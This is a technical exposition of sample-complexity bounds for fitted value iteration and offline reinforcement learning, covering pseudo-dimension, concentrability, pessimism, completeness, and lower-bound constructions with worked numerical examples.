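Each fitting error also includes the distance from TVₖ to the class. Since nobody knows in advance which functions Vₖ will occur, Munos and Szepesvári use the worst case over the class. This is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from Tf to the nearest function in F over all f in F. In an earlier version of the analysis, Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, had required this distance to be below a tolerance. In the 2008 paper it is a separate term, and the loss is at most

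2γ/(1 − γ)² · C^(1/p) · (inherent Bellman error)

plus the remainder and an estimation error that, up to constants and logarithms, has the order (d/N)^(1/(2p)) + (1/M)^(1/2), where d is the pseudo-dimension of F.

It is not enough for F to contain V⋆. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a counterexample in 1996. Two states both lead to the second state, and there are no rewards, so V⋆ is zero everywhere. The class has one weight w and assigns the value w to the first state and 2w to the second. It contains V⋆, at w = 0, and its pseudo-dimension is 1. With γ = 0.9, both targets equal 1.8w, and least squares picks the new weight

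(1.8w + 2 · 1.8w)/5 = 1.08w.

Starting from w = 1, the weight is about 47 after 50 rounds and keeps growing. No sampling is involved, so the failure is not due to estimation error. The inherent Bellman error is infinite, because the distance from the targets to the class is 0.57w and w can be arbitrarily large. Capping the weight at 1/2 makes this error finite, at about 0.29, but the iterates then stay at 1/2, which gives the second state a value of 1.

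If a small change in the state changes the reward and the distribution of next states only slightly, then TV is smooth for every bounded V, even one that is not smooth, because T averages V over the next states. A class that approximates all functions this smooth well therefore has a small inherent Bellman error. Munos and Szepesvári use this to show that the loss tends to zero if the class grows with the sample size at a suitable rate.

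Given a budget of n simulated steps per action in one round, the best split samples a number of states N of order d^(1/(p+1)) · n^(p/(p+1)). For p = 2, d = 10 and a million steps per action, that is about 21,500 states with 46 steps per action from each, ignoring constants and logarithms. With p = 2, the estimation error then falls like n^(−1/6). The same proof technique gives n^(−1/4) for ordinary regression. The rate is slower here because some of the budget goes to repeated steps from the same state, which reduce the bias of the maximum.

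### A simulated replacement problem

Munos and Szepesvári tested the algorithm on a problem with a known solution. The state x measures how much an owner has used a product, such as the mileage of a car. At each step the owner either keeps the product and pays 4x for maintenance, or replaces it and pays 30. Each period of use adds a random amount to x, 2 on average. The discount factor γ is 0.6. The best policy is to replace the product once x exceeds about 4.87. Its value is −18.7 for a new product and −48.7 for any product due for replacement.

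The states range from 0 to 10 and μ is uniform, so its density is 0.1. The density of the next state is at most 0.5, so C is at most 5. For p = 2, the loss is at most 7.5 · √5 ≈ 16.8 times the inherent Bellman error, plus the other terms.

The experiment fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 for K = 20 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. With N = 100 and M = 10, the largest error of V_K fell at first as the degree rose, because the approximation improved, and then rose because of overfitting. Raising M to 100 or N to 1,000 reduced the overfitting. This pattern matches the bound, since the inherent Bellman error falls and the pseudo-dimension rises with the degree. The paper plots the error of V_K instead of the policy's loss because the policy became nearly optimal so quickly.

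The bound's numbers are far from the experimental results. The largest possible absolute value here is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. For degree 4, p = 2 and an accuracy of 1, Lemma 1 requires more than 10¹⁵ sampled states.

### Using one sample in every round

Drawing a new sample in each round is wasteful and often impossible. If the learner reuses one sample, Vₖ depends on the same states used to fit Vₖ₊₁. The target TVₖ is then random, so Pollard's inequality for the class of errors f − TV with V fixed no longer applies. Uniform convergence solves this problem, as it does for f̂ in ordinary regression. Since the fitted function and the previous estimate can each be any member of F, the proof needs a cover of all differences f − Tg with f and g in F.

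Combining a cover of F with a cover of the functions Tg gives such a cover, whose size is at most the product of the two sizes. Munos and Szepesvári cover the functions Tg by assuming that f changes smoothly with its parameters. Haussler's bound makes this assumption unnecessary because it holds for every distribution of inputs, including the distribution of next states. At any state, Tg and Tg′ differ by at most γ times the sum, over the actions, of the average gap |g − g′| at the next state. A cover of F under the distribution of next states is therefore also a cover of the functions Tg, with a radius at most γ|A| times as large.

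In the worked example, covering pairs raises N from 75 million to about 161 million. M also has to grow by a factor of order d, because the averages over simulated steps now have to be accurate for every g in F, not just for one fixed Vₖ. In return, the learner draws the sample only once and reuses it in every round. Munos and Szepesvári estimate that reuse is better when the number of rounds K exceeds the pseudo-dimension of the class of differences. The best K is of order 1/(1 − γ), so reuse is better when γ is close to 1.

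Munos and Szepesvári compared fresh and reused samples on the replacement problem, using polynomials of degree 5, N = 100 sampled states and K = 10 iterations. One version drew a new sample in every iteration, with M = 10 next states for each state and action. The other reused a single sample with M = 100, so both simulated 10,000 steps per action. Over 50 runs, reusing the sample barely increased the bias and clearly reduced the variance.

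### Learning from a single trajectory

Without a simulator, the learner may have only a record of one system running under a fixed policy, such as the log of an industrial controller. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) prove a bound for this case in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. Each round of their algorithm, a form of policy iteration, estimates the Q-function of the current policy π and then switches to the policy that is greedy for this estimate.

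To estimate Q^π, the algorithm looks for a function f that is close to T^π f, where T^π is the Bellman operator with the action of π in place of the maximum. Minimising the average of (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π(s′)))² over the record is biased towards functions that are too flat, because this average includes the variance of the next value, which depends on f. Suppose the reward is zero, γ is close to 1, and the next state has value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct value 1/2 then has an average squared error of about 1/4, which comes from this variance, while a function that is 1/2 everywhere has almost no error. Fitted value iteration avoids this bias because its targets come from the previous function, so the variance is the same for all candidates.

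Antos and colleagues remove the variance with a second function h from the same class, which predicts the target r + γf(s′, π(s′)). They subtract the squared error of h from that of f, and the variance cancels because both errors contain it. The algorithm picks the f that minimizes this difference when h is the best predictor in the class. For linear classes, this gives the same result as least-squares policy iteration.

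Consecutive states in a trajectory are not independent, so Pollard's inequality does not apply directly. The proof assumes that the dependence fades quickly, with the mixing coefficient β_m falling exponentially with a power of m. This coefficient measures how much knowledge of the past can change the probability of events m steps later. The proof then cuts the trajectory into blocks of k steps and uses every other block. These blocks are at least k steps apart, so they are almost independent, and replacing them with independent copies adds only a small term to the failure probability.

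For example, suppose β_m = e^(−m/5) and the record has a million steps. With blocks of 100 steps, there are 5,000 blocks of each kind, and the extra term is about 0.00002. But the exponent in Pollard's inequality now contains the number of blocks instead of the number of steps, so the bound is no tighter than it would be with 5,000 independent samples. If β_m falls only like a power of m, the bound improves only logarithmically with the length of the record.

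The greedy policy π causes a further difficulty because it comes from an earlier estimate Q′, which depends on the same data. The value f(s′, π(s′)) uses a different component of f wherever Q′ favours a different action, so the proof has to control every function pieced together in this way. The boundaries between the pieces depend on comparisons between two functions in the class. Antos and colleagues therefore define the VC-crossing dimension as the VC dimension of the sets {x : f₁(x) ≥ f₂(x)} with f₁ and f₂ in the class.

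The VC-crossing dimension of a class of functions is at least as large as its pseudo-dimension, and the two are equal for a vector space. The VC-crossing dimension can be infinite even when the pseudo-dimension is small. Suppose h₁, h₂, … is again the list of all functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at finitely many numbers and 0 elsewhere, and the class consists of the constants 2n and the functions 2n + hₙ − 1/2. To shatter three points, a class needs three functions none of which lies entirely above another, but here only the two functions with the same n can cross. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 2. However, 2n + hₙ − 1/2 exceeds 2n exactly where hₙ = 1, and every finite set of positive integers is the set where hₙ = 1 for some n, so the VC-crossing dimension is infinite. The paper has a similar example in which all functions are bounded, smooth and increasing.

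Antos and colleagues left open whether their bound needs a finite VC-crossing dimension, and how large this dimension is for neural networks. For ReLU networks, we can bound the dimension by counting patterns layer by layer. The sign of f₁ − f₂ depends on the parameters of two networks, so the same argument works with twice as many parameters. For the value network with 4,545 parameters, this gives a bound of about 225,000 on the VC-crossing dimension, compared with 107,250 on the pseudo-dimension.

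In the final bound, the two dimensions combine into an effective dimension

3|A| · Pdim(F) + |A|(|A| − 1) · (VC-crossing dimension of F),

where F is the class for the values of a single action. With ten features and four actions, this is 240. The estimation error falls like N^(−1/4) in the length N of the trajectory, up to logarithms, and the number of rounds enters only through its logarithm. The multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ)² and the concentrability coefficient are the same as before. The policy that produced the record also has to try every action in every state with at least some fixed probability.

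### Continuous actions

All these bounds grow with the number of actions, so they are useless when there are infinitely many, as for a motor whose torque can be any number in an interval. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Munos and Szepesvári, 2007) shows that better proofs alone would not fix this, because a class of Q-functions with finite pseudo-dimension can produce a class of functions max_a Q(s, a) that is not learnable.

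In their example, the states and the actions are both the positive integers. Let S₁, S₂, … list all finite sets of states, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be 1 if a = i and s is in Sᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The class of all Qᵢ has pseudo-dimension 1. Shattering two state-action pairs would require one function that is 1 at both pairs and another that is 1 at only one of them. Only Q_a can be 1 at a pair (s, a), so these would be the same function. However, the maximum of Qᵢ(s, a) over all actions is 1 exactly when s is in Sᵢ, so these maxima shatter every finite set of states. The class of maxima therefore has infinite pseudo-dimension, and infinite fat-shattering dimension at every margin below 1/2.

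The proposed remedy replaces the maximum over actions with a search in a second class Π of policies. In each round the algorithm fits Q as before, then picks the policy π in Π with the highest average of Q(s, π(s)) over the recorded states. If every Q in F changes only gradually with the action, covers of Π and F together give a cover of the functions Q(s, π(s)). The effective dimension is then 2 · Pdim(F) plus the pseudo-dimensions of the policy's coordinates, and it no longer depends on the number of actions.

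However, the estimation error falls much more slowly, like N^(−1/(4(D+1))) for actions with D coordinates. The regression makes the error small on average over all actions, but the greedy policy depends on the error at a single action. With one coordinate between 0 and 1, an error with slope at most 1 can form a spike of height 0.1 at one action and still average only 0.01. With D coordinates, the average of such a spike is proportional to its height to the power D + 1. At the N^(−1/(4(D+1))) rate, halving the estimation error takes 256 times as much data for one coordinate and about four billion times as much for a robot arm with seven joints.

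### Faster rates

The slow rates partly reflect the use of Pollard's inequality, which ignores that the squared error of a nearly optimal function varies little. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse fitted Q-iteration on n independent transitions with a finite class. They assume Bellman completeness, which means that Tf lies in F for every f in F. Every regression is then realizable, whatever the previous estimate was, and the fast rate applies. The mean squared fitting error falls like log(|F|/δ)/n, so its root falls like n^(−1/2). After the errors have passed through the rounds, a loss of at most ε · Vmax requires a sample of order

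C · log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴).

The factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is the square of the 1/(1 − γ)² in the multiplier. For an infinite class, a term of order d · log n again replaces log|F|.

| Analysis | Data | Estimation error falls like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and Szepesvári, p = 2 | simulator | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Antos and colleagues, finitely many actions | one trajectory | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
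| Antos and colleagues, one continuous action | one trajectory | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Chen and Jiang | independent transitions | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Completeness is a strong assumption, and a larger class does not necessarily come closer to meeting it. Adding a function f to F keeps Q⋆ in the class if it was already there, but it can break completeness because Tf may lie outside the enlarged class.

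Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, examine when a learner can do without completeness. They use a fixed horizon of H steps and define the Bellman error of f as the mean squared difference between f and Tf on the data, averaged over the steps. If this error is e, the greedy policy loses at most 2H√(Ce). But e is hard to estimate because of the same variance term that Antos and colleagues had to cancel. If each record contains two independent next states, half the squared difference between their values is an unbiased estimate of that variance. The learner can then subtract it and minimise the Bellman error directly, without assuming completeness.

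The bound on the Bellman error contains the Rademacher complexity of the class, which is the expected value of the largest average any function in the class attains when its values are given random signs. Chaining shows that this complexity is of order √(d/n) for a class of pseudo-dimension d. The loss depends on the square root of the Bellman error, so it falls like n^(−1/4) when the class contains Q⋆. Measuring the complexity only among functions close to the best one gives faster rates. Duan and colleagues prove that, with only one next state per record and no further assumptions, every algorithm fails in the worst case unless the sample size grows polynomially with the number of states.

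## What does it imply for learning a policy from fixed data?

The bounds for fitted value iteration require data that cover the states and actions every policy could visit, but records from real systems rarely do. A hospital's records contain the treatments its doctors chose, and a robot's log contains the movements of whatever controller was running. The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, written μ here. A better policy acts differently, so its value depends on actions with few records or none.

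### Trusting the lowest plausible value

This mismatch does the most harm when the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the records contain 10,000 trials of one action that succeeds 60% of the time, and five trials of each of ten other actions that succeed 40% of the time. The probability that at least one of the ten succeeds in four or more of its five trials is about 60%. When that happens, the learner picks one of the worse actions and loses 0.2 expected successes per decision.

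Pessimism replaces each estimate with the lowest value that is plausible given the data. With Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 11 actions at 95% confidence, it subtracts 0.73 from an average of five trials and 0.016 from an average of 10,000. Even an action that succeeds in all five of its trials gets a value of 0.27, so the learner keeps the action with 10,000 trials.

The same idea works for whole policies. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and L(π) its lowest value under any function that fits the data well. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L. If the true function is among those that fit, then J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) for every π, and therefore

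J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

The loss against π depends only on how uncertain the value of π is, so the data need to cover only one good policy.

### Policy transfer coefficients

Nguyen-Tang and Arora ask how the pseudo-dimension and the quality of the data together determine this loss. They start with contextual bandits, where each record consists of a context x, an action a and a reward between 0 and 1, and actions do not affect later contexts. The class F contains the true average reward f⋆, and for each of the K actions the functions f(·, a) have pseudo-dimension at most d. The behaviour policy μ has policy transfer exponent ρ and policy transfer factor C towards a target policy π if

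(E_π[f⋆ − f])^(2ρ) ≤ C · E_μ[(f⋆ − f)²] for every f in F.

The right-hand side is the squared error on the data, which regression makes small. The left-hand side contains the error in the value of π, which matters for the decision. The two coefficients thus measure how much a small regression error limits the error in that value.

For ρ = 1, the factor C is never larger than the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio of π's probability of an action to μ's. The condition can also hold when that ratio is infinite. For example, suppose patients have a severity x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a new treatment works for all of them. Doctors gave it with probability x³, so mild cases almost never received it. The standard treatment is known to be worth 1/2. For every t, the class contains the function that predicts the new treatment works only for patients with severity t or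 higher.

The policy of giving everybody the new drug has a density ratio of 1/x³, which is unbounded. The function with threshold t underestimates this policy's value by t, and its mean squared error on the data is t⁴/4. The condition therefore holds for ρ = 2 with C = 4, but no finite C works for ρ = 1. A pessimistic learner gives the new drug only above the lowest severity at which it worked in the records. With 10,000 records, this severity is about 0.13 on average, and the learner loses 0.064 per patient. Halving the loss takes 16 times as many records.

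Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a similar example with a continuum of actions, and another at the opposite extreme. In the second, the behaviour policy draws actions from one circle around the origin and the target policy from another. The reward is 1 on one side of some line through the origin and 0 on the other. The two policies have no action in common, but every such line cuts both circles in half, so every function in the class gives the target policy the correct value of 1/2. The exponent ρ can then be arbitrarily close to 0.

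### A loss no algorithm can avoid

For ρ ≥ 1, C ≥ 1 and n ≥ 4^(ρ−2) · Cd records, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that every algorithm has a worst-case loss of order at least

(Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ)).

Their construction has d equally likely contexts and two actions. The safe action gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. The risky action gives reward 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 in some contexts and (1 − ε)/2 in the others, and the class allows every combination, so its pseudo-dimension is d. The behaviour policy takes the risky action with probability ε^(2ρ−2)/C, which satisfies the transfer condition.

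Determining whether the risky action is better in a given context takes about 1/ε² trials of that action in that context. The data contain n · ε^(2ρ−2)/(Cd) such trials per context. The two numbers are equal when ε^(2ρ) = Cd/n. At that value of ε, any learner still chooses wrongly in a fixed share of the contexts, with regret ε/2 in each.

With d = 10, C = 4 and n = 400,000, each context has 40,000 records. For ρ = 1, the critical ε is 0.01 and the behaviour policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time. This gives 10,000 trials per context, just enough to detect a difference of 0.01. For ρ = 2, the critical ε is 0.1 and the behaviour policy takes the risky action only 0.25% of the time, which leaves 100 trials per context.

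### An algorithm that nearly matches the bound

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm uses pessimism and does not need to know ρ or C.

1. Fit the rewards by least squares, and keep every function in F whose mean squared error on the sample is within β of the smallest. The tolerance β is of order (Kd log n)/n.
2. Start with a policy that picks each action with equal probability.
3. In each round t, find the kept function f_t that gives the current policy π_t the lowest average value on the recorded contexts.
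4. Multiply the probability of each action in each context by e^(η·f_t(x, a)) and rescale. This update is known as Hedge, and η is its step size.
5. After T rounds, output one of the policies π₁ to π_T at random.

Write V_t(π) for the value that f_t gives to π. The loss of π_t against a target policy π is then a sum of three parts:

J(π) − J(π_t) = [J(π) − V_t(π)] + [V_t(π) − V_t(π_t)] + [V_t(π_t) − J(π_t)].

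The difference V_t(π_t) − J(π_t) is at most zero on the recorded contexts, because f⋆ is among the kept functions and f_t gives the lowest value of them all. The difference V_t(π) − V_t(π_t) averages at most 4√(log K/T) over the rounds, by the standard guarantee for Hedge. With four actions, about 222,000 rounds bring it down to 0.01. For J(π) − V_t(π), the fast rate for squared loss shows that every kept function has a squared error of order (Kd log n)/n on the data, and the transfer condition turns this into a value error. For ρ ≥ 1 and large n, the resulting bound is of order

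(C · Kd · log(dn)/n)^(1/(2ρ)),

which matches the lower bound except for K and the logarithm.

The proof has a gap. The inequality V_t(π_t) ≤ J(π_t) holds on the recorded contexts, but the policy also has to do well on new ones. Since π_t depends on the records, this requires uniform convergence over all functions f(x, π) that can occur. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow every possible policy and bound the covering number by the product of the K covering numbers for the single actions. This bound is false even if F contains just one function, which assigns 0 to one action and 1 to the other. Varying the policy then produces every function of the context with values between 0 and 1, while the claimed covering number is 1.

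The same rate holds if F is convex, as linear classes are. The policy in round t depends only on the average of the earlier functions f₁, …, fₜ₋₁, which belongs to F when F is convex, so the number of rounds enters the bound only through a logarithm. Neural-network classes are generally not convex, but the learner can skip Hedge and pick the policy with the highest pessimistic value from a fixed class, such as the greedy policies of the networks. This adds an error of order √((p log n)/n), where p measures the complexity of the policies, and for ρ ≥ 1 the loss falls at the same rate in n.

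The table uses the same numbers as before, with two actions and 95% confidence.

| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate (Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ)) at n = 400,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Lower bound with its constants | 0.00011 | 0.0026 |
| Main term of the upper bound with its constants | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Data needed to halve the rate | 4 times | 16 times |
| Records for a rate of 0.01 | 400,000 | 4 billion |

The bounds have the same order of growth, but their constants differ by a factor of about 3,400 for ρ = 1 and 230 for ρ = 2.

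Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave the case ρ < 1 open. Their lower bound does not apply there. Their upper bound does not improve on the usual √(Kd/n), because the learner still has to estimate averages over contexts from a sample.

### From one decision to many

In a Markov decision process with a fixed horizon of H steps, Nguyen-Tang and Arora need more than realizability. For every policy π, the class has to contain the Q-function of π, and the Bellman operator of π has to map the class for each step into the class for the step before it. With pseudo-dimension at most d for each step and action, they obtain

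- a lower bound of order (H²Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ)),
- an upper bound of order H · (H²C · Kd/n)^(1/(2ρ)), up to logarithms.

The bounds differ by K and a factor of H. For H = 10, ρ = 1 and the numbers above, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1 if we ignore K, on a scale where the total reward is at most 10. Bringing the upper bound down to the lower one would take H^(2ρ) times as much data, or 100 times for ρ = 1 and 10,000 times for ρ = 2. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suggest that algorithms that take the variance of the returns into account could close the gap. At ρ = 1, their analysis improves the rate from the n^(−1/4) of earlier analyses to n^(−1/2). This improvement uses the same covering argument, so it needs the same restriction on the class or the policies.

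### Replacing completeness with weights

Completeness matters because the squared Bellman error contains a variance term that a learner cannot remove with one next state per record. Zhou (2023), in *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration*, and Zhou and Qu (2023), in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, avoid the square. They use a weighted average of the Bellman errors,

E_μ[ τ(s, a) · (r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a)) ],

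where τ is a weight function and q(s′, π) is the average of q(s′, a′) over the actions of π. Noise in the next state averages out, so one next state per record is enough.

The most informative weight is the density ratio of π, which is the share of discounted time π spends at (s, a) divided by the probability of (s, a) in the data. With this weight, the expression equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − q(s₀, π)), where s₀ is the starting state. If γ = 0.9 and the expression is at most 0.01 in absolute value, q(s₀, π) is within 0.1 of J(π).

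Zhou's learner keeps every q in a class Q whose weighted error is small for all weights in a class Ω. It then scores each policy by the lowest q(s₀, π) among the kept functions and picks the policy with the highest score. Zhou and Qu describe the same idea as a Stackelberg game. The leader chooses a policy, anticipating that the follower will look for a q with a low value and a small weighted error. Zhou and Qu take the weights from a ball in a kernel space, where the worst weight has a closed formula.

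Both analyses assume that Q contains the Q-function of every policy in a class Π, up to an error ε_Q, and measure the classes by Pollard's pseudo-dimension. Zhou adds the pseudo-dimensions of Q, Π and Ω. Zhou and Qu need only those of Q and Π, because the kernel handles the weights. If each class has pseudo-dimension 10 and the weights are at most 2 in size, the complexity term in the bound is about 138 for Zhou and 72 for Zhou and Qu.

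Both papers split the loss into four errors, which they define using an auxiliary distribution ν that lies between the data distribution and the target policy's visitation distribution.

| Error | Cause | Zhou | Zhou and Qu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | finite sample, amplified by the mismatch between ν and the data | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| Bias | the target policy visits recorded pairs more often than ν does | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
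| Misspecification | Q misses some Q-functions | √ε_Q | √ε_Q |
| Extrapolation | the target policy visits pairs with no records | does not shrink in general | does not shrink in general |

Choosing ν close to the data reduces the uncertainty but increases the bias. With the complexity terms above and 100,000 records, the uncertainty is about 0.037 for Zhou and 0.090 for Zhou and Qu, excluding constants and the mismatch factor.

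Zhou and Qu's algorithm had the highest score on 10 of 15 standard tasks with simulated robots and mazes. They also ran a simulation with a known optimal policy, in which the loss fell at about n^(−1/3) for every level of exploration they tried. These experiments used a gradient-based version of the method and did not test the constants in the bound.

### When the data miss the target policy

The extrapolation error depends on the gap between the highest and lowest plausible q at pairs missing from the data. If the corridor data lack the step right from the middle cell, and Q allows any value between 0 and 1 for that step, the plausible values of always going right from the left cell range from 0 to 0.9. The true value is 0.81, but a pessimistic learner has no reason to prefer this policy because its lowest plausible value is 0.

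Both papers claim guarantees without any coverage assumption. The bound does hold for every dataset, but a lack of coverage still enters it through the extrapolation error. This error cannot always be made small, although Zhou argues that it can because ν can follow the target policy freely where there are no records. If one action is known to have reward 1/2 and an untried action has reward either 0 or 1, every learner has regret of at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

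Only the structure of Q can make up for the missing step. If a single unknown weight determines all action values, the records of other steps determine that weight, and therefore the action values at the missing step. The learner then relies entirely on the assumption that the class is right.

### When the weights are too simple

Both papers also state that realizability of the value functions is enough, and Zhou explicitly allows a misspecified weight class. A small counterexample has one state, γ = 0, and two actions that appear equally often in the data, with true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. Q contains the true function and a wrong one that assigns the actions 0.1 and 0.9, and all weights in Ω are constant. Both functions average 0.5 over the data, so the wrong one has zero weighted error and the learner never discards it.

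A policy that takes the better action with probability p has a lowest plausible value of

min(0.2 + 0.6p, 0.9 − 0.8p),

which is highest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore copies the behaviour policy and earns 0.5 forever. The best policy earns 0.8, and its density ratio is only 2, so the data cover it well. A constant kernel has the same effect in Zhou and Qu's method.

The guarantee does hold if Ω contains the density ratio of the target policy π. Every kept q then gives the value of π to within ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the tolerance for the weighted error. Since Q also contains the Q-function of the learned policy, the pessimism inequality implies that the learned policy's value is at most ε/(1 − γ) below that of π. The constant weight 1 is the density ratio of the behaviour policy, which is why both papers can guarantee a policy about as good as the one that collected the data. *Offline Reinforcement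 Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) also uses a class for the density ratio, and Zhou and Qu give its rate as n^(−1/6).

### Realizability and coverage are not enough

In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and concentrability alone do not suffice for learning from fixed data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They construct a family of decision processes with up to S states and two actions, together with a class of two functions that contains the Q-function of every policy. The concentrability coefficient is at most 16. Yet any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples has a loss of order 1/(1 − γ) on some member of the family, which is the largest possible up to a constant.

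A class of two functions has a pseudo-dimension of at most 1, but the required sample grows without limit as the number of states S grows, so no bound in terms of the pseudo-dimension and concentrability alone can hold here. With 10^18 states, which is few for camera images, the required sample is of order a million.

The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The data include states that no policy can reach, and their statistics are mixed with those of the reachable states. When there are many states, the learner cannot tell from the data which ones are reachable. With a simulator that could generate further steps from the recorded states, concentrability and a function class containing the Q-functions of all policies would be enough. Contextual bandits also avoid the problem because they have no next states, so Nguyen-Tang and Arora need only realizability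 there.

Foster and colleagues prove a second lower bound for data generated by a mixture of policies, which cannot include unreachable states. Up to constants, the required sample size is at least the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C ≥ 64 bounds the concentrability coefficient. At C = 64 the term 2^(C/32) is only 4, so the bound is too small to matter. It reaches a million only if C is at least 640 and γ is at least 0.95. Data from real policies can therefore be just as uninformative, but only when coverage is poor and the horizon is long.

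### Completeness can fail too

Bellman completeness is the usual extra condition. It is enough when the data cover all policies, as the analysis of fitted Q-iteration showed. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that it is not enough when the data cover only the optimal policy and the class is only known to contain Q⋆.

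In the example, the agent first chooses between two actions, u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other leads to a random state in a large group A. States in B lead to a final state where a safe action gives a reward of 1. States in A lead to a final state where the safe action gives 0 and, of two other actions, one gives 1 and the other −2. In the final states, the data contain only the safe action.

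Q⋆ gives both groups the same value, since an agent who knows the rewards can get 1 from either. A learner who does not know which of the two untried actions gives a reward of 1 has to take the safe action, so it needs to reach group B. It can identify the first action that leads there by detecting the difference Δ in the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. It can also look for a state that appears both as the outcome of a first action and as the start of a recorded second step, which takes about √S samples if there are S states. Until one of these methods succeeds, the learner loses about 1/2.

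For Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, both routes require on the order of 10,000 samples, and the number grows without limit as Δ shrinks and S grows. Yet the class has four functions and satisfies completeness, and the density ratio of the optimal policy is at most 2. In simpler problems, a learner that cannot distinguish two actions that differ by Δ loses only Δ.

The result does not contradict Nguyen-Tang and Arora's upper bound, which requires the class to contain the Q-functions of all policies. With such a class, the learner can work out the lowest plausible value of any policy. A class of candidates for Q⋆ gives only the value of the optimal policy under each candidate. Many methods therefore look for the candidate with the lowest optimal value and act optimally for it.

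Liu and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose one candidate assigns values 1 and 0 to actions x and y, and another assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. The second candidate has the lower optimal value, so the method chooses y and loses 1 if the first candidate is true. A learner that compares actions by their worst-case values chooses x and loses at most 0.02.

Liu and colleagues therefore split the loss into the error in estimating Q⋆ and a decision complexity, which measures how well a single policy can do against all remaining candidates. Either completeness or a weight class that contains the density ratio of the optimal policy controls the estimation error. The decision complexity needs a separate condition, and is bounded if the best action in every state beats the others by a fixed gap or if the reward includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With such a penalty, a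 sample of order 1/ε² is enough for a loss of ε, measured with the penalty included.

Completeness is not always necessary either. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) shows that reweighting the regressions can replace it when the task is only to evaluate one given policy. Each record is weighted by the policy's density ratio, computed with a discount factor β that may differ from γ. Each round then multiplies the error by at most γ/√β, which is about 0.95 for γ = β = 0.9.

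In the two-state counterexample of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, β = 0.9 gives the first state a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.95, because the policy spends nearly all its time in the second. With these weights, least squares multiplies the parameter by 0.912 each round instead of 1.08, and after 50 rounds it has fallen from 1 to about 0.01, close to the correct value of zero. In practice the learner must estimate the density ratio, so van der Laan and Kallus need one class that contains the Q-function and another that contains the ratio. Their proof also requires a convex class of value functions, which excludes neural networks of a fixed width.

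## How large should a value network be for the data available?

The guarantees for learning from fixed data assume that the function class contains the right value functions or close approximations of them. A larger network can approximate them more closely but needs more records, because the bound on its pseudo-dimension grows with its size. For a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers, this bound is of order WL log W. If the regression target is smooth, the two effects balance at a network size that depends on the number of records n.

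### How closely a network can follow a smooth target

A function has smoothness 1 if its values change by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs. It has smoothness 2 if its first derivatives satisfy the same bound, and so on. The smoothness α can also be fractional. In reinforcement learning, the smoothness comes from the environment, because the Bellman operator averages over next states. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that Q⋆ has smoothness α if the densities of the reward and the next state do.

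Suppose the state and action together consist of D numbers between 0 and 1. The cube of all inputs can be divided into h^(−D) small cubes with side h. By Taylor's theorem, a polynomial can match the target inside each small cube to within a constant times h^α. Each polynomial has a fixed number of coefficients, so W parameters allow a side of about W^(−1/D) and an error of order W^(−α/D). A ReLU network can achieve the same error, up to logarithmic factors, if its depth grows like log n.

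With α = 2, halving the side of the cubes cuts the error to a quarter. In 4 dimensions this takes 16 times as many parameters, and in 20 dimensions about a million times as many.

### The size that balances the two errors

Let f⋆ be the function that one regression tries to learn, f_W the network closest to it, and A the mean squared distance between the two, which has order W^(−2α/D). The learner picks the network f̂ with the smallest sample error. The excess of a network f is again its squared error minus that of f⋆, with true average E(f − f⋆)². Bernstein's inequality and a cover of the class show that, with high probability and for all networks at once,

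|sample excess − true excess| ≤ ½ · true excess + e,

where e has the order WL log W / n, up to a factor log n. Since f̂ fits the sample at least as well as f_W,

½ E(f̂ − f⋆)² ≤ sample excess of f̂ + e ≤ sample excess of f_W + e ≤ (3/2)A + 2e.

The squared distance between f̂ and f⋆ is therefore at most 3A + 4e, even if the class does not contain f⋆.

Without constants and logarithms, the bound is W^(−2α/D) + W/n. The two terms are equal at

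W = n^(D/(2α+D)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+D)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no regression method has a faster worst-case rate for targets of this smoothness. The slow rate in high dimensions therefore comes from the problem itself, and replacing the pseudo-dimension with a sharper complexity measure could not improve the exponent.

| α = 2 | D = 4 | D = 20 |
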